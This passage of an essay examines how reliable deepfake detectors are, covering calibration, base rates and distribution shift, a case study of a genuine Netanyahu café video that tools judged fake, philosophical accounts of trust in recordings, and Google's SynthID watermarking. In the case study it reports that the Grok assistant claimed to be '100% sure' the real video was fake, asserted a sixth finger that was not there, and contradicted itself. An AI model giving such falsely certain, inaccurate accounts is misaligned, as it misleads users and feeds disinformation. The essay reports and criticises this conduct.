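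The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a detector separates fakes from genuine items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. On Deepfake-Eval-2024 the figures are:

| Detector | AUC, images | AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-source detector, as released | 0.56 | 0.63 |
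| Best open-source detector after training on part of the collection | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Best commercial detector in the original study | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| BitMind's system, 2026 | 0.915 | 0.822 |

Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, so the last row reports a company's test of its own product. The product's lead over the older commercial detector on images is within the margin of error.

They also report that when the threshold is set so that the system wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine items, it catches 58 percent of the fake images but only 24 percent of the fake videos. A flag on a video then multiplies the odds that it is fake by about 24, while no flag multiplies them by 0.77. If an assistant ran this detector on the clip of the minister's resignation and found nothing, the woman who asked would have only slightly more reason than before to think the clip genuine.

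### From pixels to a score

A typical detector takes frames from a video, often crops them to the face, and feeds the pixel values into a neural network. During training, developers adjust the network until it gives high numbers to known fakes and low numbers to genuine frames. The number, z, can have any value, and a standard formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

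A z of 0 becomes 0.5, and a z of 2.2 becomes 0.9. For a whole video, the software may average the scores of a few dozen frames.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every z would leave it unchanged, but a score of 0.9 would become 0.99. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that the scores are calibrated, and researchers have to measure that separately. They sort the test items by score and divide them into groups, then compare the average score in each group with the share of items that are fake. The average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the groups, is the *expected calibration error*. Suppose a test has 1,000 frames in five groups of 200:

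| Group | Average score | Share that are fake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The gaps add up to 0.50, so the expected calibration error is 0.10. The gap is largest, at 0.20, for the frames with the highest scores. Someone who took those scores at face value would expect 5 percent of the frames to be genuine, but 25 percent are.

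A low calibration error doesn't make a detector useful either. In this example 48 percent of the frames are fake, so a program that scored every frame 0.48 would have a calibration error of 0 but wouldn't help find the fakes.

### What happens on unfamiliar forgeries

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, measured AUC and calibration error for three detectors. Two, Xception and EfficientNet-B4, are convolutional networks, which combine patterns from small patches of an image. The third is a transformer built on CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions. The detectors' developers had trained all three on face swaps. Biswas ran them on forgeries from 20 or 21 generators, including programs that swap faces, animate them or create entire faces.

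The AUC ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 and the calibration error from 0.02 to 0.58. Calibration error rose as AUC fell, with correlations of −0.98, −0.98 and −0.95 for the three detectors (−1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Xception had an AUC of 0.94 and a calibration error of 0.08 on BlendFace, a face-swapping program from 2023. On PixArt, which created entire faces, its AUC was 0.43 and its calibration error 0.58.

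This correlation arises largely because the detectors gave low scores to unfamiliar fakes, which worsens both measures. Biswas paired the forgeries from every generator with genuine frames from the same collection, so the main difference between generators was how high the fakes scored. When fakes get lower scores, the AUC falls because fewer of them outrank the genuine frames, and the calibration error rises because more of them have scores near 0.

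Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, offer an explanation for why detectors miss fakes from unfamiliar generators. A network trained on one generator's fakes tends to respond to that generator's flaws, such as odd noise or inconsistent edges. Images from a generator without those flaws get low scores. A low score therefore shows only that an image lacks certain flaws, which is also true of many good fakes.

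In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) took nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces and tested them on clips that seven recent video generators had made of people speaking in public. The detectors had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.70 on these clips, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on a 2025 collection of manipulated faces. One detector had an AUC of 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine, so it would usually rate a genuine clip as more likely to be fake than a generated one.

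How closely a forgery resembles a detector's training data seems to matter more than how new the forgery is. Biswas expected to find that detectors go out of date, but a generator's release date made almost no difference to raw calibration error once he had taken AUC into account. Xception did well on a face-swapping program from 2023 but worse than chance on Wav2Lip, which dates from 2019.

### Repairing the scores

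Biswas found that miscalibration is easy to correct with labelled examples of the new forgeries. He fitted a curve that converts the detector's scores into observed frequencies, using half of the frames from each generator, and checked it on the other half. The calibration error fell to between 0.008 and 0.06 for every detector and generator. About 100 labelled frames were usually enough.

The repair makes the scores correct as probabilities, but it can't make the detector better at distinguishing fakes from real images. For PixArt, the calibration error fell from 0.58 to 0.02, mostly because the new scores stayed close to the overall share of fakes. A user would learn that the detector is little help on these images, which is much better than getting a confident wrong answer.

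People who run detectors rarely have labels for new forgeries. To imitate their position, Biswas fitted the calibration curve on six face-swapping programs and applied it unchanged to all 21 generators. The average calibration error was 0.03 where Xception's AUC was above 0.85, and 0.45 where the AUC was below 0.60. Calibration error also varies greatly for BitMind's system, which doesn't recalibrate its scores. Miyachi and Uys measured an error of 0.028 on one set of AI-generated images and 0.479 on a set of face swaps that included compressed, shrunken and digitally enhanced copies.

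An earlier version of Biswas's paper reported that calibration stayed poor even with labels. He traced this to an error in how his program grouped the frames. When a detector can't separate fake frames from genuine ones, a well-fitted curve gives nearly all of them the same score. The program left tied frames in the order of the data file, which listed genuine and fake frames separately, so some groups were all genuine and others all fake. If 83 percent of frames are fake and every frame has a score of 0.83, the calibration error should be 0. But the all-fake groups have a gap of 0.17 and the all-genuine groups a gap of 0.83, for an average of 0.28. Breaking ties at random removed the problem, along with some differences between demographic groups that he had also reported. A detector's track record therefore also depends on the software used to compute it.

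Yang and colleagues propose correcting a detector by adding a constant to every z, which amounts to moving the threshold between "real" and "fake". They choose the constant that gives the fewest errors on a few labelled images or, if there are no labels, estimate it from the distribution of the scores. They call this calibration, but it is meant to get more verdicts right, and a score of 0.9 still needn't mean a 90 percent chance that the image is fake. Adding a constant also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can help a detector that ranks the new fakes above genuine images but gives them all low scores, but it can't fix Xception's poor ranking of PixArt images.

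New training data can improve the ranking itself. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and its AUC on Grok Imagine rose from 0.67 to 0.97. But its AUC on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 0.70, and training on a different generator, LTX 2.3, lowered the average. BitMind retrains continually on forgeries that competitors are paid to produce. Its April 2026 version caught 92 percent of fake images and 80 percent of fake videos that those competitors made more than two months later. These results are good, but the competitors who supplied the test also help supply the training data.

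### When the share of fakes changes

One kind of shift has an exact correction. If the fakes and the genuine items are each like those used for calibration, and only the mix has changed, then

new odds = score ÷ (1 − score) × (new prior odds ÷ prior odds in calibration)

About 83 percent of the frames in Biswas's main tests were fake, which gives prior odds of 83 to 17. A calibrated score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where 1 item in 100 is fake, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the formula gives

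9 × (1/99) ÷ (83/17) ≈ 0.019

or a probability of just under 2 percent. The score looks high, but in a collection that is 83 percent fake it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8. A score of 0.7 from the same detector would be evidence that a frame is *genuine*, because it is lower than the 83 percent one would assume without looking at the frame.

A percentage such as the 96.9 percent that one detector gave to a real video of Benjamin Netanyahu is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the makers calibrated the score and, if so, on what mix of items. Even someone who knows the mix can't use the formula to correct for a new kind of forgery. Yang and colleagues derive the same correction in logarithmic form, but their equation has a second term for changes in the fakes themselves, and that term is usually unknown.

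### People against detectors

People might do better to trust their own eyes when detectors face unfamiliar material. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, with half the videos in each set fake. One set came from YouTube footage. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee, and the researchers swapped their faces using publicly available tools. People judged 74 percent of the YouTube videos and 78 percent of the home videos correctly, compared with 61 and 54 percent for the average detector.

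People also had a better sense than the detectors of when they might be wrong. On the home videos, people's confidence averaged 90 percent when they were right and 77 percent when they were wrong. The detectors averaged 82 and 80 percent, so their high-confidence scores were hardly more likely to be correct than their low-confidence ones.

Postiglione and colleagues nevertheless report almost the same calibration error for people and detectors on these videos, about 0.10. The detectors' figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The paper's formula averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and that average can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. The detectors' average confidence was about 0.81 and their accuracy was 0.54, so their calibration error should be at least 0.27.

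Algorithms can outperform people at detecting fake still images. Science News, in *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, describes an experiment in which about 2,200 people rated 200 faces and did no better than chance, while one algorithm was right about 97 percent of the time and another 79 percent. People did better on videos, as the headline indicates. Such averages also hide differences between generators. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people faces from five generators and found that faces from newer generators weren't always harder to detect.

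On the recent clips that Shykula and colleagues collected, people and machines performed about equally well. Student volunteers recognised 53 percent of the fakes and 76 percent of the genuine clips, or about 64 percent on average, and the best detector could also get about 64 percent of the fakes and 64 percent of the genuine clips right. The researchers describe the 53 percent as barely above chance, but the volunteers called only 24 percent of the genuine clips fake, so a volunteer's verdict of "fake" is still some evidence, though weak, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2.

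Volunteers couldn't distinguish genuine clips from those that one generator, LTX 2.3, had made from a starting image. They called 25 percent of the generated clips fake, almost exactly the rate for genuine clips. Several detectors had AUCs of about 0.8 on the same clips, so the software was responding to traces that people couldn't see. A person who finds nothing wrong with a video therefore can't conclude that a detector was mistaken to flag it.

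*Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested 225 people and seven conventional detectors on genuine and AI-manipulated videos, and both groups did poorly. The people recognised 45 percent of the fakes and 67 percent of the genuine clips. One detector flagged every video, so its flags carried no information. Another, WaveRep, had the lowest overall accuracy because it caught only 12 percent of the fakes. But it wrongly flagged just 0.5 percent of genuine videos, so a flag from it was stronger evidence than a flag from any of the other six. Ranking detectors by overall accuracy can therefore mislead someone deciding whether to believe a flag.

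People aren't well calibrated either. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants recognised 79 percent of real videos and 72 percent of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both. Their calibration error was 0.24 for real videos and 0.32 for deepfakes. Both errors are probably overestimates, because each person seems to have judged only about four videos.

Detectors can also fail in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues found that they passed unfamiliar fakes as real. In the study by Postiglione and colleagues, the video was genuine in all eight cases where the detectors' combined score was confidently wrong and the people's wasn't. That is only eight cases, seven of them home videos, but the difference between the studies has a plausible explanation. Yang and colleagues assume that genuine images stay much the same and only fakes change. But a shaky phone recording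 is also unfamiliar to a detector trained on well-lit, front-facing footage, and its compression and noise may resemble signs of forgery.

### Which track record applies

If the woman with the clip learned which detector her assistant uses and looked up its accuracy, she would find many answers. Her clip shows a politician, a messaging app has probably compressed it, and if it is fake, a particular generator made it. The clip belongs to all of these classes, and the detector may have a different error rate for each. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which class should determine the probability for a single case the *reference-class problem*. A track record supports trust only for items that are similar to those tested in relevant ways, and someone has to decide which similarities are relevant.

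Using the narrowest class for which there is enough evidence would fit Fricker's requirement that a hearer have evidence about this speaker on this subject. This is hard to do with a detector because the feature that matters most is often which generator made the item. If the clip is genuine, no generator made it, and if it is fake, the woman doesn't know which one did. To look up the right error rate, she would already need to know much of what she hoped to learn from the detector.

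She may know more about what the clip would be like if it were genuine. If it appears to be a studio broadcast, she can look for the detector's false-positive rate on studio broadcasts. If that rate is very low, a flag would be hard to dismiss as a false alarm. The absence of a flag is harder to interpret. It is good evidence that the clip is genuine only if the detector would probably have caught a forgery, and that depends on the generator, which she doesn't know.

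A theory of how the detector works could help, as physics does with the mercury thermometer. So far the theories are rough. BitMind's image system did worst on a generator called Hourglass, which Miyachi and Uys note generates images directly in pixels. Many other generators work on a compressed version of the image and then expand it, which may leave a trace that the detector picks up. But the system had no trouble with Imagen 3, whose predecessors also worked in pixels, so Miyachi and Uys acknowledge that the rule has exceptions.

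One can sometimes notice a shift without knowing any of the right answers. Biswas measured the entropy of a detector's scores, which is high when many of them are near 0.5 and low when most are near 0 or 1. Of the 21 generators, 14 had a calibration error above 0.1 after he applied the curve from familiar forgeries. The average entropy of Xception's scores separated these 14 from the other 7 almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Higher entropy also went with lower accuracy for the other two detectors, but only weakly for EfficientNet-B4. The distance between a detector's scores and its scores on familiar items was a less consistent warning sign, pointing in opposite directions for different detectors.

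Monitoring the entropy of batches of frames lets a detector's operator withhold doubtful verdicts. The Xception detector misclassified about 33 percent of all frames. When Biswas kept only the 40 percent of frames from the batches with the lowest entropy, the error rate fell to about 17 percent, compared with 21 percent when he kept the 40 percent of individual frames with the most confident scores. Selecting by batch entropy had no advantage when he kept 70 percent of frames, and selecting by confidence worked better for the CLIP detector, which was more accurate to begin with.

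Monitoring could miss the most dangerous case, in which a new generator's fakes all get scores close to 0. The entropy is then low, and the batch looks like a batch of genuine videos. This was less of a risk in Biswas's tests, where most frames were fake and many low scores would have been suspicious. On a platform where most items are genuine, many low scores would be normal. An operator can guard against this by having people trace the origin of a small random sample, which again requires labels, though not many.

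The woman can't do any of this with one clip, but the detector's operator, who may see thousands a day, can. Her trust could still be warranted if she had good reason to believe that the operator watches for such shifts and withholds verdicts when they appear, because she would then stop relying on the detector when there were signs of error, even though she never saw those signs herself.

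## The Netanyahu café video: a real recording judged fake

On 15 March 2026, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself ordering coffee to show that he was alive. The video was genuine, but a well-known detector put the chance that AI had generated it at 96.9 percent. Grok, the social network X's built-in assistant, told a user that it was "100% sure" the video was a deepfake.

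The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February. In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) dates the rumours from 9 March, when people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother. Two days later Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting, and a video spread that seemed to show him lying injured on rubble. AI had probably generated the video, since two workers in it merged and another vanished.

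On 12 March Netanyahu gave a press conference by video. In a blurry frame from it, his right hand seemed to have six fingers. Image generators used to make this mistake often, so people on X concluded that the video was fake and that Netanyahu must be dead. Tuquero (2026, *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*) checked the full recording and found five fingers on each hand. The lighting had probably made part of the palm look like another finger. But Grok told users on 13 March that it had checked the image and that the hand clearly had six fingers (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*).

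In the café video Netanyahu joked that he was dying for coffee and held up both hands so that viewers could count his fingers. They found new faults: the coffee didn't spill, a pocket seemed to jump, and a screen on the counter appeared to show the year 2024. NDTV (2026) quotes the reasons Grok gave for being certain: nobody had reported such an event, a prime minister wouldn't discuss secret operations in a café, and the original post described the video as unreleased AI technology. But Netanyahu's own caption read only "They say I'm what? Watch". Nilsson-Julien reports in *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* that Grok also contradicted itself when other people asked. A calibrated source is never wrong when it claims to be 100 percent sure, so one such mistake shows that Grok's "100%" was not a usable probability.

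The 96.9 percent score came from a detector offered by the company Hive. People posted a screenshot of the score, and some cited it as proof that Netanyahu was dead. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that other detectors gave the opposite result. On 16 March, Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, called the video fake in an article with a screenshot of a detector's result.

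Netanyahu posted a second video that day, filmed outdoors. A ring on his finger seemed to vanish in some frames, probably because of compression. X users called this video fake too in a Community Note, a correction that users write for posts they consider misleading. On 17 March he posted a third, in which the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, said the president had asked him to make sure Netanyahu was okay.

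### How fact-checkers established that it was real

The best evidence came from outside the video. The café, the Sataf in the Jerusalem hills, posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero compared the interior with footage that a design studio had posted in September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves. Sharper copies of the video showed the year 2026, not 2024. Netanyahu's bodyguards have worn face masks before to hide their identities, so their masks didn't show that the footage dated from the pandemic, as some viewers had thought.

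The café's own pictures are stronger evidence than the matching beams. The beams show that the video depicts the real café, but a forger could have copied them from the older footage. For the café's pictures to be part of a deception, the staff would have had to join in.

Experts also examined the footage itself. GetReal Security, a company that detects deepfakes, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. V. S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, two of the researchers who compared people with 95 detectors, got mixed results. Chowdhury's outlet sent the video to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, which passed it to three independent teams. The teams used several kinds of detector, including some that analyse lip movements, gaze and facial motion, and all three concluded the video was very likely authentic. Some of the tools flagged irregular pixels around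 the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They attributed the blurred background to a phone's portrait mode.

The false verdict was recorded in sources that people might check for confirmation. The OECD's *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the café video as a suspected deepfake. It relies on a content creator and unnamed experts who had pointed out visual anomalies. Someone who already doubted the video because of such claims might mistake the entry for a second source.

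### What 96.9 percent could mean

Even if Hive's score was calibrated, it has to be corrected for the base rate. Suppose Hive calibrated its detector on a collection in which half of the clips were fake. The score then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.969 ÷ 0.031, or about 31.3. If only 2 percent of clips comparable to the café video are fake, the prior odds are 2 to 98, and the corrected odds are

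31.3 × 2/98 ≈ 0.64

or a probability of about 39 percent. The video would still be more likely to be real than fake. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside Hive knows what share of fakes its scores assume.

The 2 percent is also a guess, and the answer depends heavily on which clips count as comparable. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies war footage, told Chowdhury that it takes far more evidence to show that a video is AI-generated if it comes from an official government account than if it is a random TikTok video. If 1 in 1,000 videos on official government accounts is a deepfake, the same score gives only a 3 percent probability that the video is fake.

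Someone who believed Netanyahu was dead would start from much higher odds that the video was fake, since a supposedly new video of him would have to be fake or old. But much of the case for his death rested on the sixth finger, which fact-checkers had already explained. Hagin noticed that when people learned one of their clues was wrong, they moved on to the next without reconsidering their conclusion.

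### Five detectors and fifteen war photographs

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested Hive and four other detectors in April and May 2026 (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It took 15 genuine images of the war from sources such as Reuters, the *New York Times* and Google Earth, and used AI to make two versions of each. One version improved the lighting and blurred unnecessary background details. The other changed the meaning, for example by making a ship appear to sink. A score of 50 percent or more counted as a flag. The table shows how many of the 15 images in each group the tools flagged.

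| Tool | Unedited | Lightly edited | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | published figures conflict |

The tools gave 75 verdicts on unedited photographs, and 10 (13.33 percent) were wrong. ScamAI made 6 of these errors. Hive and Sightengine made none, but they may be much less reliable than that suggests, because each tool judged only 15 photographs. A detector that wrongly flagged 18 percent of genuine photographs would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 15. The sample is also too small to show that Hive and Sightengine are better than AI or Not, which made one error.

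ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause detectors to flag real images as fake, and that photographs from war zones often have several of these features. This is another example of distribution shift. On its website, AI or Not claims 98.9 percent accuracy on a public academic collection, which may contain few such photographs.

If a detector's makers lower its threshold for flagging an image, it catches more fakes but also flags more genuine pictures. In NewsGuard's test, Sightengine flagged no unedited photographs but missed 10 of the 15 edited ones whose meaning had changed. Its founder said the tested version is meant to flag only images that AI has generated or heavily edited.

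Whether AI or Not escapes this trade-off depends on what the user wants to know. If the question is whether AI altered the picture, the tool flagged 28 of the 30 edited images and 1 of the 15 unedited ones, a likelihood ratio of 14. If the question is whether the picture shows what happened, the lightly edited images should count as genuine. By that count, AI or Not flagged all 15 misleading images but also 14 of the 30 genuine ones, a ratio of only about 2. None of the four tools with usable figures does better than 2.5 on the second question. ScamAI's co-founder explained that even a small enhancement leaves traces of AI editing, so the tool will flag it.

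Blachez and colleagues think Hive gave the café video a high score because a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background. Hive didn't reply to their questions about the video. The audit is consistent with this explanation, since Hive flagged none of the unedited images but 4 of the 15 with enhanced lighting and a blurred background. If Hive flags genuine clips of this kind at the same rate, the likelihood ratio of a flag is at most 3.75, and with a base rate of 2 percent, a flagged clip has at most about a 7 percent chance of being fake. This figure is very rough, because the audit used only a few still images and a score of 96.9 percent may be stronger evidence than a bare flag. Still, it suggests that the blur may matter as much as the base rate.

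### Detectors as a way to deny real events

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron use "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people get from deepfakes, which is that they can dismiss a real recording as fake once the public knows that recordings can be faked. A detector that wrongly flags a real recording makes this easier because its result looks like a scientific finding. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* describes several cases in which people used detection tools or forensic-looking images to support conclusions they had already reached. In one, they spread "heatmaps" to discredit authentic images of a strike on Niloofar Square on 1 March. DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* cites a *Guardian* report that AI tools had labelled genuine photographs of graves in the Iranian city of Minab as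 fake.

More than one side was responsible. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an authentic photograph that some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad dismissed as AI-generated. Victims of the strike then had to prove that their dead and their grief were real.

A screenshot of a flag is weaker evidence than the flag itself, because the person who posted it may have tried several tools and chosen the result they liked. In NewsGuard's audit, ScamAI flagged 6 of the 15 unedited photographs, and the five tools together made 10 false flags. So someone with access to all five could have produced a screenshot of a flag for between 6 and 10 of the unedited photographs. They could also have produced one for every picture whose meaning had changed, because AI or Not flagged them all. The likelihood ratio of such a screenshot is therefore between 1.5 and 2.5. Even this range may be too high,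 since anyone determined to discredit a picture can also crop or compress it and try again.

An event may have happened even if an image of it is correctly flagged as fake. After a strike killed children at a school in Minab, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a bloodstained backpack. Chopra reports that the picture was very likely AI-generated, although the deaths were real. Someone who learns this should stop treating the picture as evidence and may reasonably trust the account less, but other evidence for the strike is unaffected. A fake café video would have been some reason to suspect that Netanyahu was dead, because his office would have needed a motive for faking it. It wouldn't have proved that he was, since he might have been ill or in hiding.

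### Recordings as a backstop to testimony

Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they correct false testimony, as the Watergate tape did, and give people who might be recorded a reason to speak carefully. Rini thinks recordings can do this because they are more like perception than testimony. For example, Rini once saw a painting of a Sicilian temple, remembered the site differently, and looked up a photograph, which showed that the painter had rearranged the view. The photograph could settle the question because it depended much less than the painting did on what its maker wanted to show.

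Rini worries more that people will stop believing real recordings than that they will believe deepfakes. In a "backstop crisis", someone dismisses an important recording as fake, experts argue over the details, and the public divides along partisan lines. After enough of these crises, a recording would be only as credible as the person who made it. People would also have less reason to speak carefully, because they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them.

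A case like Netanyahu's had occurred before Rini wrote. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke and months out of public view. Some opponents said the video was a deepfake and that Bongo was dead. The video was probably genuine, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

The café video supports part of Rini's argument. Rini observes that a second recording used to strongly support the first, because few people could fake one overnight. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said no camera had captured the incident. Reporters then found two videos that showed it from different angles. In 2026 Netanyahu posted three videos in three days, and many sceptics took each as further proof of fakery.

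But fact-checkers had good evidence within about two days, and most of the experts agreed, so this was not the kind of crisis Rini imagined, in which weeks of expert argument settle nothing. It is also unclear how many people were really in doubt. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared about 219,000 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count may include posts that mocked or denied the claim.

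Cavedon-Taylor (2025) objects in *Deepfakes and Democracy* that predictions of chaos have mostly failed. Attempts to influence elections with deepfakes seem to have had little effect, perhaps because politics already contains so much spin and lying that deepfakes can't make it much worse. His argument concerns elections, so it doesn't rule out harm in a war or a coup. But it partly fits this episode, since many people who rejected the café video already believed that Netanyahu was dead and might have rejected any evidence from his office.

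I think the episode suggests that a recording alone no longer settles a question for people who distrust whoever published it, which is a more modest claim than Rini's. That distrust had some basis. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) notes that the lab's researchers had found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

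### Fake barns

Another argument concerns whether people who believed the café video as soon as they saw it knew that it was real, or merely had a true belief. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, compares such viewers to Henry, a character in a well-known thought experiment. Henry is driving through countryside full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He points to a building and says it is a barn, and by luck he has picked the only real one.

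Many philosophers deny that Henry knows it is a barn, because he could easily have pointed to a façade and believed the same thing. On this view, knowledge requires *safety*, meaning that a belief formed in the same way in similar circumstances could not easily be false. If deepfakes are common and viewers can't recognise them, someone who believes a genuine video could easily have believed a fake instead. Matthews argues that, on one leading account of knowledge, people would then know nothing from online videos, even genuine ones. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) presents this as something that may happen soon.

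The argument applies well to someone who believed whatever appeared on their phone. A few days before the café video, the same habit would have led them to believe that Netanyahu was lying on a heap of rubble. The argument applies less clearly to someone who believed the café video because they thought nobody could fake such a video. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, told Chowdhury that AI still couldn't convincingly fabricate just any scene in a real place with full consistency. If so, the café video could not easily have been fake, just as barn façades don't threaten a belief about a cathedral that nobody knows how to imitate. But this defence gets weaker as video generators improve.

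A better defence is to form the belief in a different way, as Henry could by getting out of the car and walking behind the barn. People who read about the café's own pictures and the matching interior did something similar, because those checks would probably have exposed a forgery. Asking Grok was not such a check, because it gave contradictory answers, and a user who was told the video was real could easily have been told the opposite.

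Not everyone accepts the argument. Matthews mentions studies in which people without philosophical training tended to say that Henry does know. Even if the argument succeeds, it is no reason to think that any particular video is fake. If Henry learns about the façades, he should suspend judgement or check. He should conclude that he is looking at a façade only if façades are common enough. Fake videos may not have been that common. By April, the news agency AFP had debunked more than 500 false claims about the war, and at most a quarter of them involved AI.

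### Norms and sources

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) thinks that Rini is mistaken about why people could trust recordings. He denies that a photograph was ever as independent of other people as perception is. Newspaper photographs were trustworthy because photographers and editors followed rules for taking, editing and captioning them, and punished colleagues who broke those rules. On this view, deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence.

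His main evidence is historical. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again. Two years later, Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, with dates and the names of the people shown. In the United States, newspapers altered photographs so routinely that in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". After that, journalists came to see themselves as professionals who report facts, and "fake", once a neutral word for a technique, became an insult, even though cameras had not become harder to misuse.

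Fact-checkers settled the café case in a way that fits this account well. They asked who had posted the video, who else had been there and what the place looked like in older footage. They also used detectors, but their conclusion didn't depend on them.

The account also helps explain what was wrong with Grok's reasoning. Habgood-Coote discusses the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's analysis of the inference "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Not having heard about something can be a good reason to doubt it, but only if news organisations would have reported it by then if it were true. Grok inferred that the visit hadn't happened from a lack of reports on the same day.

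Habgood-Coote is less convincing on two points. In 2023 he described most deepfakes as obviously flawed, which is no longer true. He also suggests that communities can police fakes by calling them out. X's users tried this through Community Notes in March 2026 and denounced a real video, which shows that people can enforce a norm against fakes and still be bad at recognising them.

Detectors can still be useful despite this episode. According to the University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu's Lab Tools Help Debunk Fake Netanyahu Video*, fact-checkers used one to help expose a fabricated video of Netanyahu's death, which also contained visible inconsistencies. Habgood-Coote follows Goldberg in holding that a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the people who design, operate and maintain it follow appropriate norms. By that standard, the practices around detectors are still poor. Blachez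 and colleagues found no agreement in the industry about what counts as AI-generated, and the tools don't show how much editing will trigger a flag. A reasonable norm would be for users who post a score to include the results of any other tools they tried.

Relying on sources has a drawback, which Rini mentions in a footnote. Recordings have helped people whose word others tend to discount, such as Black Americans who filmed police violence. These people lose much of that help if a video is only as credible as its source. Netanyahu had an ambassador, a café and the world's press to vouch for him, while a family in Minab may have only a phone. WITNESS now helps human rights groups establish that their footage is real before anyone challenges it, but Alberto Fittarelli of the Citizen Lab points out that not everyone has the means to verify everything.

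## Google's SynthID: checking for a hidden watermark

Hive's detector may have given the café video a high score because of its blurred background, which many genuine videos also have. A *watermark* reader instead looks for a hidden signal that the maker of an AI tool put into the content. When Google's AI makes or edits an image, video or audio clip, Google's watermarking system, SynthID, adds a pattern to the pixels or sound that people can't see or hear but a matching program can find. Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026).

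*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced on 7 October that Google was opening its watermark reader to the public. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the reader finds marks in content from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao, and that Apple will follow soon. Before that, most people had to ask Google's chatbot, Gemini, which could find only Google's marks, or use OpenAI's website, which could find only OpenAI's. Google had also named ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, as an adopter of SynthID, but the reader's front page lists only the other four. A notice on the page reads, "This is not a general AI detector".

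### Putting the mark in and finding it again

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google marks pictures. The system consists of two neural networks. The encoder, f, takes a finished image, x, and returns a nearly identical image, f(x), that contains the mark. The decoder, g, takes any image and judges whether the mark is there. The developers train the two networks together to make this average as small as possible:

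loss(g(T(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(T(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The loss is high when the decoder gives the wrong answer. T is a random change of the kind pictures undergo online, such as cropping, compression or rotation. The first term therefore trains the networks to produce a mark that survives such changes, and the second trains them not to find marks in unmarked images. d measures how different two images look, and the condition at the end keeps the mark invisible by requiring this difference to be at most ε.

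A stronger watermark would survive more damage to the image, but people would start to notice it. Logos and pixel art are especially difficult because they have few places to hide a watermark. During development, Google's staff compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, and were satisfied if they could pick out the marked one only about half the time, as they would by guessing.

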